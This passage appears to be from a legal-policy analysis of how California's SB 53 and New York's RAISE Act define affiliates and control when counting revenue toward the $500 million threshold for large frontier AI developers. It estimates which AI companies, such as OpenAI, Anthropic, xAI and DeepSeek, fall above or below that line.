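Control also passes through intermediaries. If a holding company owns 60% of a cloud firm, and the cloud firm owns 60% of a chip designer, all three companies are affiliates of one another, because the holding company controls the cloud firm, which controls the chip designer. This is true even though the holding company's indirect stake in the chip designer is only 36%.

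The controller need not be a company. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, defines "person" to include individuals, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert" (§ 1420). SB 53 doesn't define the word. The New York wording could matter if three investors each hold 20% of a laboratory's votes. None of them controls it alone, but if they agree to vote together, the group counts as one person with 60% of the votes. The act does not explain how to measure a group's revenue. The obvious method is to add up the members' revenues, which could put the laboratory over the $500 million threshold.

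New York's list of what counts as a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a government is probably not a person under the RAISE Act. If a foreign state owned a developer, its tax revenue would then not be added to the developer's. The revenue of the state's other companies might still be added, because the definition of an affiliate requires only that two persons be under common control, not that whoever controls them be a person.

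### What "control" could mean

Federal securities law is the most likely source of a definition of control. Casemine's *17 CFR 230.405* (2016) reproduces the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405, which defines an affiliate in nearly the same words as the two acts. Rule 405 also defines control, as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting shares, a contract or other means. Another federal securities rule, reproduced by FindLaw, uses the same test. The test has no percentage threshold and depends on who can determine how the company operates in practice.

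Merger law instead defines control by a fixed percentage. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rules for reporting planned large mergers (16 CFR § 801.1), a person controls a corporation by holding at least 50% of its voting securities or by having a contractual power to appoint at least half of its directors. A person controls a partnership by having a right to at least 50% of its profits, or of its assets if it dissolves.

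California's Consumer Privacy Act also has a 50% test, but a minority owner can still have control, much as under the practical test. Under § 1798.140 of the Civil Code, a person controls a business by owning or voting more than half of any class of its voting shares, by having power over the election of most of its directors, or by having the power to exercise "a controlling influence" over its management.

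New York's insurance law defines control twice. The general definition, in § 107(a)(16), which the New York State Senate publishes, is the practical test. The second, in § 1501 of FindLaw's *Insurance Law*, applies to groups of companies that include an insurer and adds a presumption that anyone with 10% of a company's votes controls it. The investor can rebut the presumption by showing that it lacks the power to direct the company. Being an officer or director does not by itself amount to control. New York's banking law (§ 143-b) also presumes control at 10% when somebody buys a stake in a bank.

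Other federal rules fall between 10% and 50%. The arms-export rule in FindLaw's *§ 22.120.40 Affiliate* presumes control at 25% of the votes if nobody else holds as many. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, from the rules on foreign investment, a "dominant minority" of the votes can give an investor control, whether or not it uses that power.

A court would probably choose the practical test for both acts. The acts' definition of an affiliate closely follows Rule 405, and New York's Department of Financial Services already uses the practical test in its cybersecurity rule. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, courts must also construe that act liberally to achieve its purposes. This favours a test based on actual power over one that a dominant owner could escape by holding 49% of the votes.

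The case for adopting a percentage is weaker. A 50% test would be easier for outsiders to check, and under § 22757.14 California's Department of Technology is to favour such tests when it recommends changes to the definitions. But that instruction is about changing the definition, so it gives a court little reason to read a percentage into the present one. New York's lawmakers also used percentages where they wanted them. Section 1428 of the RAISE Act requires privately held developers to list owners of 5% or more, and publicly traded ones to list owners of 50% or more. It does not describe either group as controlling the developer.

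DIGIT could remove the doubt in New York by defining control in a rule. An insurance regulation in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* specifies which statutory meaning of control applies to each kind of company. The RAISE Act contains no such cross-reference, even though Governor Hochul had complained in her memorandum on the original bill that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to DWT. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, restates the act's definition of an affiliate in its commentary but does not explain what control means.

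### How the tests treat different owners

The table applies three of these tests to five possible owners of an AI laboratory.

| Owner | Practical test | 50% merger test | New York's 10% presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor with 30% of the votes and two of seven board seats | Probably no control | No control | Control presumed |
| Founder with 12% of the shares but 58% of the votes | Control | Control | Control presumed |
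| Nonprofit with few shares but a contractual right to appoint most of the board | Control | Control | No presumption, but control in fact |
| Venture fund with 15% of the votes | Probably no control | No control | Control presumed |
| Individual with most of the votes in the laboratory and in a carmaker | Control of both | Control of both | Control of both presumed |

The choice of test matters most for the minority investor. If it is a technology company with $100 billion in revenue, a 10% presumption could put a laboratory with $50 million in sales over the $500 million threshold. Under the practical test, the investor probably lacks control, because its two directors cannot outvote the other five. That could change if the remaining shares are so widely scattered that 30% usually wins a vote, or if a contract lets the investor set the budget or choose the chief executive. A right to veto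 a few major decisions, such as a sale of the company, is weaker evidence of control, because it lets the investor block those decisions but not run the business. Supplying all of the laboratory's chips does not by itself give the investor control.

The founder controls the laboratory through super-voting shares. Suppose the founder owns 12 of every 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 88 shares have one vote each. The founder then has 120 of 208 votes, or about 58%. The founder's own revenue is unlikely to matter, since a salary is not business revenue in the ordinary sense. But any other company the founder controls is also an affiliate of the laboratory.

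A nonprofit parent can control a laboratory without owning much of it. If the nonprofit can appoint and remove most of the directors, it can direct the laboratory's policies, and its revenue is added to the laboratory's. Often no one controls the nonprofit itself, because a nonprofit usually has no shareholders. A single trustee on a board that chooses its own members does not control the nonprofit, and neither does a donor who only gives money. A donor who can appoint most of the trustees probably does control it, and the donor's companies would then be affiliates of the laboratory too.

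A venture fund that holds 15% of many companies normally controls none of them, so its investments do not make those companies affiliates of one another. But if a fund buys majority stakes and controls a laboratory with $20 million in revenue and ten software firms with $50 million each, the group has $520 million in revenue before counting any of the fund's own.

The merger test and the practical test can also give different results when one manager runs several funds. The manager decides how each fund votes its shares, so under the practical test the manager may control the companies in all of them. Under the merger test, whoever is entitled to at least half of the profits or assets of a fund organised as a partnership controls it. If those rights are spread among many outside investors, nobody controls the fund, and the companies in one fund are not affiliates of those in another.

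In the individual's case, both acts count the carmaker's revenue towards the laboratory's total. New York's definition of a person expressly includes individuals. SB 53 has no such definition, but its wording closely follows securities law, where control by an individual counts. *17 CFR 230.601*, a federal securities rule published on CustomsMobile, separately states that an individual who controls an issuer is its affiliate.

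Family ownership is less clear. The FTC's merger rules attribute the holdings of spouses and their minor children to each of them, but neither AI act has such a rule. If one spouse controls a laboratory and the other a retailer, the companies are affiliates only if one person has power over both or, in New York, the couple act in concert.

### Adding up a group

Suppose a holding company with $15 million in revenue of its own controls a cloud firm and an AI laboratory that has trained a frontier model. It also has a stake in a retailer but does not control it.

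| Company | Holding company's stake | Revenue | Counted in full | Counted by ownership share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | – | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| AI laboratory | 100% | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Cloud firm | 60% | $450 million | $450 million | $270 million |
| Retailer | 20%, without control | $3 billion | $0 | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **$505 million** | **$325 million** |

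The text is better read as counting all of the cloud firm's revenue, which would make the laboratory a large frontier developer. The acts have no category for partial control, and they add the revenue of the developer and its affiliates without any reduction for outside shareholders. A parent's consolidated accounts likewise include all of a controlled subsidiary's revenue, and show separately how much of the profit belongs to the other owners.

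By the same reasoning, none of the retailer's revenue counts, not even a fifth of it, but this depends on the meaning of control. Under a presumption that a 10% stake gives control, the holding company would have to prove that it did not control the retailer. If it failed, the total would rise to $3.505 billion.

Sales between companies in the group are harder to deal with. Suppose $10 million of the cloud firm's revenue comes from selling computing power to the laboratory. Adding the companies' separate revenues gives $505 million. If the group leaves out the internal sale, the total is $495 million and the laboratory is not a large developer.

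The wording slightly favors $505 million. Each affiliate is a separate person with its own revenue, the cloud firm earned $10 million from its customer, and neither act requires a developer to subtract such sales. The best argument for $495 million is the word "collectively". Money that one member pays another is not revenue that the group as a whole has earned, and consolidated accounts remove it for that reason. Removing it also fits the purpose of finding well-resourced developers, because a group does not become richer by selling to itself. A court that used consolidated accounts to interpret "revenue" could reasonably choose the lower total.

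A developer's own consolidated accounts also cover only the developer and its subsidiaries, not its parent or sister companies. A developer that follows the advice to check its "consolidated gross revenue" could therefore miss most of the revenue that counts. It has to start from the accounts of the company at the top of the group. If an individual is at the top, there may be no consolidated accounts for the whole group, and someone has to combine the figures of companies that normally report separately.

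### A narrower way to count affiliates

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, has used a narrower method before. Its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) contains its cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies. The rule defines affiliates broadly, using the practical test of control, but counts only some of them when measuring a company's size.

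The rule places extra duties on what it calls Class A companies. A company qualifies if it meets a $20 million revenue test and has either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. It must meet the revenue thresholds in each of the last two fiscal years. For these calculations, an affiliate counts only if it shares information systems, cybersecurity resources or any part of a cybersecurity programme with the regulated company. The extra duties include independent audits and tighter control of privileged accounts, according to Gutierrez, Williams and Lindsay (2024), in *NY Banking Brief*.

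The New York State Department of Financial Services (2022) first proposed to count the revenue of a company and all its affiliates. An insurance brokers' association objected to the broad definition and its treatment of affiliates, according to CIAB's *NYDFS Releases Updated Proposed Second Amendment to Part 500 Cyber Regulations*. The department added the shared-systems limit in its revised proposal of June 2023 and kept it in the final rule.

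The same rule counts affiliates differently when it exempts small companies. One way to qualify is to have less than $7.5 million in yearly revenue for three years. That figure includes the company's revenue from everywhere but only the revenue its affiliates earn from business in New York, whether or not they share systems with the company.

The RAISE Act has neither limit. If it counted only affiliates that shared systems with the laboratory, the result in the example could change. If the laboratory shared systems with the cloud firm but not with the holding company, its total would be $490 million, and the laboratory would not count as large.

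DIGIT probably could not add this limit by rule. The department wrote the definition of a Class A company itself, so it could choose which affiliates to count. In the RAISE Act, however, the legislature defined affiliates and required developers to add their revenue. DIGIT could implement that definition with a rule explaining what control means, but a rule that ignored companies under common control would contradict it.

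It also makes sense for the two tests to differ, because they serve different purposes. An attacker may be able to move between companies that share computer systems, so limiting the cybersecurity test to those companies fits the risk that rule addresses. The AI revenue test is meant to identify developers with the resources to carry heavier duties, and a rich parent can pay for a laboratory's safety staff even if the two companies share no systems.

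### When a company changes hands

Neither act specifies when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. That could be when someone assesses whether the developer is large, or at some time during the measuring year. In the second case, the developer might count either the affiliate's revenue for the whole year or only what it earned while the two were affiliated.

Suppose an independent laboratory earns $50 million a year, and a company that earns $800 million a year buys it on 1 July 2027. Suppose instead that the laboratory has belonged to that company for years and becomes independent on the same day. If both companies earn their revenue evenly through the year, the results are as follows.

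| Period | Count current affiliates | Count the measuring year's affiliates for the full year | Count the measuring year's affiliates only while affiliated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory bought:** January to June 2027 | Not large | Not large | Not large |
| July to December 2027 | Large | Not large | Not large |
| 2028 | Large | Large | Not large |
| **Laboratory sold:** January to June 2027 | Large | Large | Large |
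| July to December 2027 | Not large | Large | Large |
| 2028 | Not large | Large | Not large |

The part-year method gives $450 million for 2027 in both cases, which is the laboratory's $50 million plus half of the other company's $800 million. The laboratory is therefore not large in 2028, although the full-year method would give $850 million. By 2029 the two methods give the same result, because ownership does not change during the measuring year.

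The wording slightly favours counting the revenue of current affiliates. The definition uses the present tense for a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer, and only the revenue has to come from the past. This reading also fits the purpose of the test, since a laboratory can use a new parent's money as soon as the purchase closes and loses access to its former parent's money after a sale.

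However, the phrase "collectively had" could describe a group that already existed during the measuring year. That reading would fix a developer's status for each calendar year and make it easier to predict. Accounting practice supports the part-year method, because a buyer's consolidated accounts normally include a new subsidiary's revenue only from the date of purchase. None of these arguments is decisive, so a laboratory that joins a large group mid-year cannot safely assume that its duties will start the following January.

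If current affiliates count, an acquisition can make a developer subject to the full duties immediately, because the AI acts have no grace period. The cybersecurity rule, by contrast, gives a company that loses its exemption 180 days to comply.

A developer that has already registered in New York must also renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the frontier model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. If a buyer takes over the whole laboratory, the model may stay in the laboratory's name, but the purchase would normally still require a renewal because the list of owners changes. The renewal rule does not determine which year's affiliates count, because only a large developer has to file a statement.

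### Do the affiliates have duties too?

Counting an affiliate's revenue can make a developer large, but it does not make the affiliate a developer. In the worked example, the cloud firm has not trained a frontier model, so it does not have to publish a framework or report incidents. The main penalty sections name only the large frontier developer, so if the laboratory breaks the law, those sections do not authorise a penalty against the holding company just because its revenue counted.

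A parent can still owe duties because of its own conduct, since anyone who initiates the training of a frontier model is a frontier developer. If the parent ordered the training run, paid for it and directed the work, an attorney general could argue that it initiated the training and is therefore a frontier developer. Under New York's definition of a person, the attorney general could also argue that the parent and the laboratory acted in concert and were one developer. Neither argument would succeed if the parent only owned a laboratory that made its own decisions.

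If two affiliates have each trained a frontier model, each is a frontier developer, and both are large if their combined revenue exceeds $500 million. Each large developer must have a framework that covers its own models. Neither act expressly lets a company adopt its affiliate's framework, whereas the cybersecurity rule allows this for security programmes. But neither act prevents two companies from publishing the same document if it accurately describes what both do.

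The acts are less clear about one affiliate's use of another's model. A developer deploys a model by making it available to a "third party", and the acts do not address whether a sister company is one. The cybersecurity rule excludes affiliates from its definition of a third-party service provider. If affiliates are third parties under the AI acts, the laboratory must publish a transparency report before or when it gives the cloud firm access to a new model for ordinary use. If they are not, the use is probably internal, in which case the laboratory has no report to publish, but the summaries it sends the states must cover any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from that use.

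The separation between companies also affects safety staff in California. Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids "a frontier developer" to retaliate against covered employees. If the holding company employs the laboratory's safety team and is not itself a frontier developer, it could argue that the section does not cover it. The employees could still rely on Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law. But that section protects reports of legal violations, so it might not help an employee who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

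## Which AI companies are above the line, and which are below it?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, are almost certainly large frontier developers in 2026 and will remain so in 2027. No company is publicly known to be in the middle tier, which is for frontier developers that are not large. At least seven laboratories could be in it, depending mostly on how much computing power they have used to train their models.

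### Who has passed 10^26 operations?

Few developers publish the computing power behind their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The mid-2025 version has 33 models but puts only two above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 and rates that figure as high-precision. It estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Opus 4 but calls that figure speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

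Two sources disagree about whether OpenAI had passed the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI's largest estimate on the list is 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5, but the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, counted three models above the threshold and named OpenAI and xAI among their developers. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring computing power from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by that much, the true figure is above 10^26.

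The estimates may also be too low for the legal test. The statutes add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, but Epoch AI does not separately count new versions built on the same model. Epoch AI also gives no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which go through a lot of reinforcement learning.

A rough calculation shows who could afford to pass the threshold. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The run would then need

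10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. A cluster of 20,000 chips would finish in about five months. Staff, data and failed experiments would add to the bill, which is why Senator Wiener's figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is also plausible.

The biggest developers can easily afford this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google also lease extra capacity from SpaceX. It would be very surprising if Anthropic, Google or OpenAI had not trained a model above 10^26 by the end of 2026. The case for Meta is a little weaker, because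 its largest model on the 2025 list, Llama 4 Behemoth, had a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 while it was still in training. Meta needed to double that in a later model.

### Companies that are large on their own revenue

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Its 2025 loss does not affect its status, because the test counts revenue before expenses. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That implies about $17 billion for the two quarters together. OpenAI's own revenue exceeds the $500 million threshold, so its status does not depend on how much influence its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation,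 or its minority shareholder, Microsoft, has over it.

Anthropic is far above the $500 million line. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 and $33.242 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to its stock-market filing, as reproduced by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra also estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for the year.

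It is harder to determine who controls Anthropic. A trust elects the majority of its directors, while a company owned by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Either could count as controlling Anthropic under the practical test described earlier. The filing also describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that has no ordinary voting rights and so gives them little power over the company. Anthropic's own revenue puts it above the line regardless of who controls it.

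Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and Meta had about $200 billion. Most of this came from advertising, but the test counts all revenue. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also earn far more than $500 million, so any of them that qualifies as a frontier developer is also a large one. Epoch AI says Microsoft and Nvidia have enough hardware for very large training runs, but it lists no model from either that used more than 10^26 operations. The biggest Nvidia model on the list, Nemotron-4 340B, used about 1.8 × 10^25.

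### How xAI's status depended on X and SpaceX

The affiliate rule mattered for xAI, which trains the Grok models. Musk founded xAI as a separate company from X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, and from SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026.

xAI meets the computing test because of Grok-3. The estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 is more than four times the threshold, so even a substantial error would leave the model above it. The law covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and xAI therefore remains a frontier developer even if its later models are smaller.

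Whether a company meets the revenue test in 2026 depends on its 2025 revenue. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports AI segment revenue of $3.201 billion in 2025 and $2.620 billion in 2024. The segment combines xAI with X, and the filing attributes substantially all of the segment's 2024 revenue to X's advertising, subscriptions and data licences.

SpaceX does not report a separate revenue figure for xAI's own products, but its accounts allow an estimate. The segment's non-advertising revenue grew by $465 million in 2025. Data licensing accounted for $88 million of this growth, and nearly all of the remaining $377 million came from X and Grok subscriptions. If X's existing subscription business did not shrink, xAI's own products brought in at most about $377 million that year.

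Two other figures are consistent with this. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* puts the segment's revenue without X's advertising at 6.7% of SpaceX's total, or about $1.25 billion. That is an upper limit on xAI's revenue, since it includes X's subscriptions and data licences. Sacra estimates that xAI without X's advertising ended 2025 at a run-rate of about $500 million, or about $42 million a month. As a growing company, xAI would have earned less than that in earlier months, so its total for the year would be below $500 million.

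| Revenue counted | Amount in 2025 | Would xAI be large in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's own products | At most about $377 million (estimate) | No |
| xAI and X | $3.2 billion | Yes |
| xAI, X and the rest of SpaceX | $18.67 billion | Yes |

SpaceX's total comes from Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). All of it counted in January 2026, before SpaceX bought xAI, only if Musk controlled both companies. SpaceX's filing describes the purchases of X and xAI as transactions "between entities under common control". That accounting description does not bind a court, but SpaceX would have trouble arguing the opposite to a regulator.

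Even if a court rejected that description, xAI would still count as large. It had owned X since March 2025, and under any reasonable reading a parent's revenue includes its subsidiary's. X's revenue from the purchase date alone, covering roughly three-quarters of a year, would be more than $2 billion. The unsettled questions about timing and whether an individual can be a controller therefore do not affect xAI's status in 2026.

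Affiliates' revenue would have mattered if SB 53 had already been in force in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. The test would have used revenue from 2024, when xAI had almost none of its own and X was still a separate company. xAI would have counted as a large developer only if Musk was treated as the common controller of xAI and either X or SpaceX. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, which did not count affiliates, the heavier duties would not have applied to xAI at all.

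SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of its votes after its share sale, so he now controls xAI through SpaceX. SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, including $7.56 billion from its AI segment, according to Gerut. Much of the segment's growth came from renting computing capacity to other companies, including competitors. That revenue also counts toward the $500 million test, so xAI will be a large developer in 2027 whether or not X's advertising revenue is included.

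### DeepSeek and its sister hedge fund

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has a similar structure. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund manager that paid for DeepSeek's early work. Liang controls DeepSeek, and if he also controls High-Flyer, the two companies are affiliates and their combined revenue counts toward the $500 million test.

DeepSeek may not meet the computing test, however. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for every active parameter and every token, a token being a short piece of text. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model, released in December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is

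6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained V3 with about one-thirtieth of the computing power set by the computing threshold. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small part of them for each token, which reduces the computing power needed to train it. DeepSeek would have to use about thirty times as much computing power on a later model before its revenue, or High-Flyer's, mattered.

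If High-Flyer's revenue counted toward DeepSeek's total, DeepSeek's status could change from year to year with the fund's performance. A fund manager's revenue is the fees it charges, since the money it invests belongs to its clients. Suppose a manager has $10 billion under management, roughly High-Flyer's scale, and charges 1% a year plus a fifth of any profit. If its funds gain 20%, it collects $100 million in fixed fees and $400 million in performance fees, for a total of $500 million. DeepSeek would be above the line after a better year and probably below it after a worse one, even if its own business had not changed. High-Flyer is privately owned and does not publish the accounts needed to tell which side of the line DeepSeek would be on.

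### Well-funded laboratories with little revenue

The revenue test is most likely to spare labs that have raised billions of dollars but have few customers. Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised about $2 billion in October 2025 to train open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

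None of this money counts towards the $500 million, because investment is not revenue. Safe Superintelligence had nothing to sell in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, a paid service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models, in October of that year, so it would have needed to earn $500 million in its first three months to count as a large developer in 2026.

No Epoch AI estimate puts any of the three above 10^26 operations, but their budgets do not rule out a training run that large. The chips for a run at the threshold would cost about $140 million, roughly 7% of the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI each raised. Safe Superintelligence publishes so little about its work that it could have completed such a run without outsiders knowing. A company would not have to finish the run to count as a frontier developer.

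These laboratories could still be above the revenue line if a large investor controlled them. Nvidia has invested in all three, and Alphabet has invested in Safe Superintelligence. If either company controlled a laboratory, the company's revenue would make that laboratory a large frontier developer as soon as it became a frontier developer. But neither is known to hold a majority of the votes in any of the laboratories or a right to appoint most of the directors. Under the practical test, the laboratories' status therefore probably depends on their own revenues.

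Selling a laboratory to a large company would have a more certain effect. Gerut mentions SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. If Cursor trained a model with more than 10^26 operations as a SpaceX subsidiary, it would be a large frontier developer even if its own revenue were small.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, a French company, was well below the threshold in 2025. Training Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the required amount, according to Epoch AI. The chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's biggest outside shareholder after a 2025 funding round, with about 11%. That stake is unlikely to amount to control under the practical test, so if Mistral trained a larger model, its own revenue would probably decide its status.

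The same list includes several Chinese models, all below 10^26. It puts GLM-4-Plus, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), at 3.6 × 10^25, and Doubao-pro, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, at 2.5 × 10^25. Qwen2.5-72B, from the online retailer Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10^24. The method used for DeepSeek gives about 3.0 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, based on published figures of 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so some of the companies may have passed the threshold since then.

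Chinese AI companies differ far more in revenue than in the models they build. Alibaba and ByteDance each have more than $100 billion in annual revenue, so either would become a large frontier developer with its first frontier model. Z.ai reported revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) for 2024. It would have needed more than eleven times that in 2025 to be above the line in 2026.

Moonshot could be a harder case, because Alibaba disclosed that it had bought about 36% of the company in the year to March 2024. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. If Alibaba had power over Moonshot's management and policies, Alibaba's revenue would count towards Moonshot's. A 36% stake does not by itself establish control under the practical test, but it would under a presumption of control at 10% or 25% if Moonshot could not rebut it.

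### Can the states reach a company with no office there?

Mistral has had an office in California, and Alibaba has had offices and a share listing in the United States. The two laws are harder to enforce against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, because their main operations are in China.

A company can have duties under either law without an office in the state. A company that sells New Yorkers access to its model probably deploys it in the state, which is enough of a connection for the RAISE Act, and courts would probably require a similar connection with California under SB 53. Because revenue from anywhere counts, a Chinese company could qualify as large without any sales in the United States, as long as the law covered its model.

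A state also needs a court with power over the company to impose a penalty. If the company is based elsewhere, the US Constitution generally allows this only when the company has deliberately done business in the state and the case is connected to that business. Selling subscriptions to Californians would probably be enough. A developer that only posts a model's weights on a public website has a better argument that it did not target California specifically.

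The attorney general then has to collect the money. A state can pursue bank accounts and other property in the United States, but courts in other countries generally refuse to enforce foreign penalties, so a $1 million fine may have little effect on a developer with no American assets. The state also cannot shift the duties to an American cloud company that hosts the developer's open-weight model, because hosting someone else's model does not make a company a frontier developer.

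### How many companies are in each tier?

The table applies both tests to the main developers. "Outside" means a company is not a frontier developer, and "middle" means it is a frontier developer but not a large one. All computing figures are estimates.

| Company | Evidence on 10^26 | 2025 revenue | 2026 revenue so far | Controlling owner | Likely status in 2026 | Likely status in 2027 | Confidence |
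|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25; later models almost certainly above | $13.07 billion | About $17 billion in April–September (estimate) | OpenAI Foundation | Large | Large | High |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26; later models almost certainly above | $4.585 billion | $33.2 billion to September | Trust or founders' company | Large | Large | High |
| Google | No figure; almost certainly above | About $400 billion (Alphabet) | Over $100 billion | Alphabet | Large | Large | High |
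| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25; later models probably above | About $200 billion | Over $100 billion | Mark Zuckerberg | Large | Large | Fairly high |
| xAI | Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 | $3.2 billion with X; $18.67 billion with SpaceX | $14.6 billion in July–September (SpaceX) | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Large | Large | High |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | No estimate above 10^26 | Far above $500 million | Far above $500 million | Not needed | Large if above 10^26 | Large if above 10^26 | Low on computing, high on revenue |
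| Alibaba, ByteDance | Listed models below 4 × 10^25 | Far above $500 million | Far above $500 million | Not needed | Large if above 10^26 | Large if above 10^26 | Low on computing, high on revenue |
| DeepSeek | V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 | Not public; High-Flyer may matter | Not public | Liang Wenfeng | Probably outside | Outside, middle or large | Low |
| Safe Superintelligence | No estimate | Little or none | Not public | No controlling investor known | Outside or middle | Outside or middle | Low |
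| Thinking Machines Lab | No estimate | Probably far below $500 million | Not public | No controlling investor known | Outside or middle | Probably outside or middle | Low |
| Reflection AI | No estimate | Probably far below $500 million | Not public | No controlling investor known | Outside or middle | Probably outside or middle | Low |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25 | Probably below $500 million | Not public | No controlling investor known | Probably outside | Outside, middle or large | Low |
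| Moonshot | Kimi K2 at 3.0 × 10^24 | Probably below $500 million | Not public | Unclear; Alibaba has held a large minority stake | Probably outside | Outside or middle, unless Alibaba has control | Low |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 | Probably far below $500 million | Below $500 million on past figures (estimate) | Unclear | Probably outside | Outside or middle | Low |

Five companies are therefore in the top tier, and none is confirmed in the middle. If both states abolished the revenue test and imposed the full duties on every frontier developer, the list of companies known to have those duties would stay the same. Counted without the rest of SpaceX, xAI had the lowest 2025 revenue of the five, at $3.2 billion with X or more than $2 billion if X counts only from the date of purchase. A threshold of $100 million or $2 billion would therefore also have put the same five companies in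 the top tier for 2026.

The seven uncertain labs are DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai. If all seven had passed 10^26 training operations and stayed below the revenue line, the revenue test would exempt seven companies from the full duties and leave five subject to them. Seven is an upper limit, and published compute estimates suggest the true number in 2026 is much lower.

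The middle tier is likely to grow as the same amount of computing becomes cheaper. In a separate study of future models, Epoch AI concludes that regulators using fixed computing thresholds will have to deal with many qualifying models or raise the thresholds over time. California and New York have kept theirs at 10^26 operations, so each year it becomes easier for a laboratory with little revenue to become a frontier developer.

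## Who decides whether a developer is large, and who can check?

In both states, the developer decides for itself whether it is large. No agency classifies companies, and a company that concludes its revenue is below $500 million does not need anyone's approval. From January 2027, New York will publish the names of companies that register as large, but California will have no such list.

### California has no register

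SB 53, which AGORA reproduces in full, does not require a developer to register, declare whether it is large, or show how it calculated its revenue. The state's filing page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, offers a portal for reporting critical safety incidents and submitting summaries of assessments of the risk from internal use of models. Developers in both tiers must report incidents, but only large developers must submit the summaries, so submitting one reveals that a developer is large.

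The Office of Emergency Services may therefore know which companies consider themselves large, but the public cannot find out from its files because the act exempts both incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. The act lets the office share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) points out that even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. The act has no such provision for internal-use summaries, and it restricts access to them to staff with "a specific need to know".

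That leaves the frontier AI framework as the main public sign that a company considers itself large. It is a weak sign, because companies published similar documents before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Sixteen companies had promised such policies at the May 2024 summit in Seoul, and four more made the same promise later.

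A policy on that list does not show that a company meets either half of the legal test. Magic, a coding startup, is very unlikely to have had $500 million in revenue, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are not known to have passed the computing threshold. A document written for SB 53 is better evidence. Anthropic published one, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, separately from its older voluntary policy.

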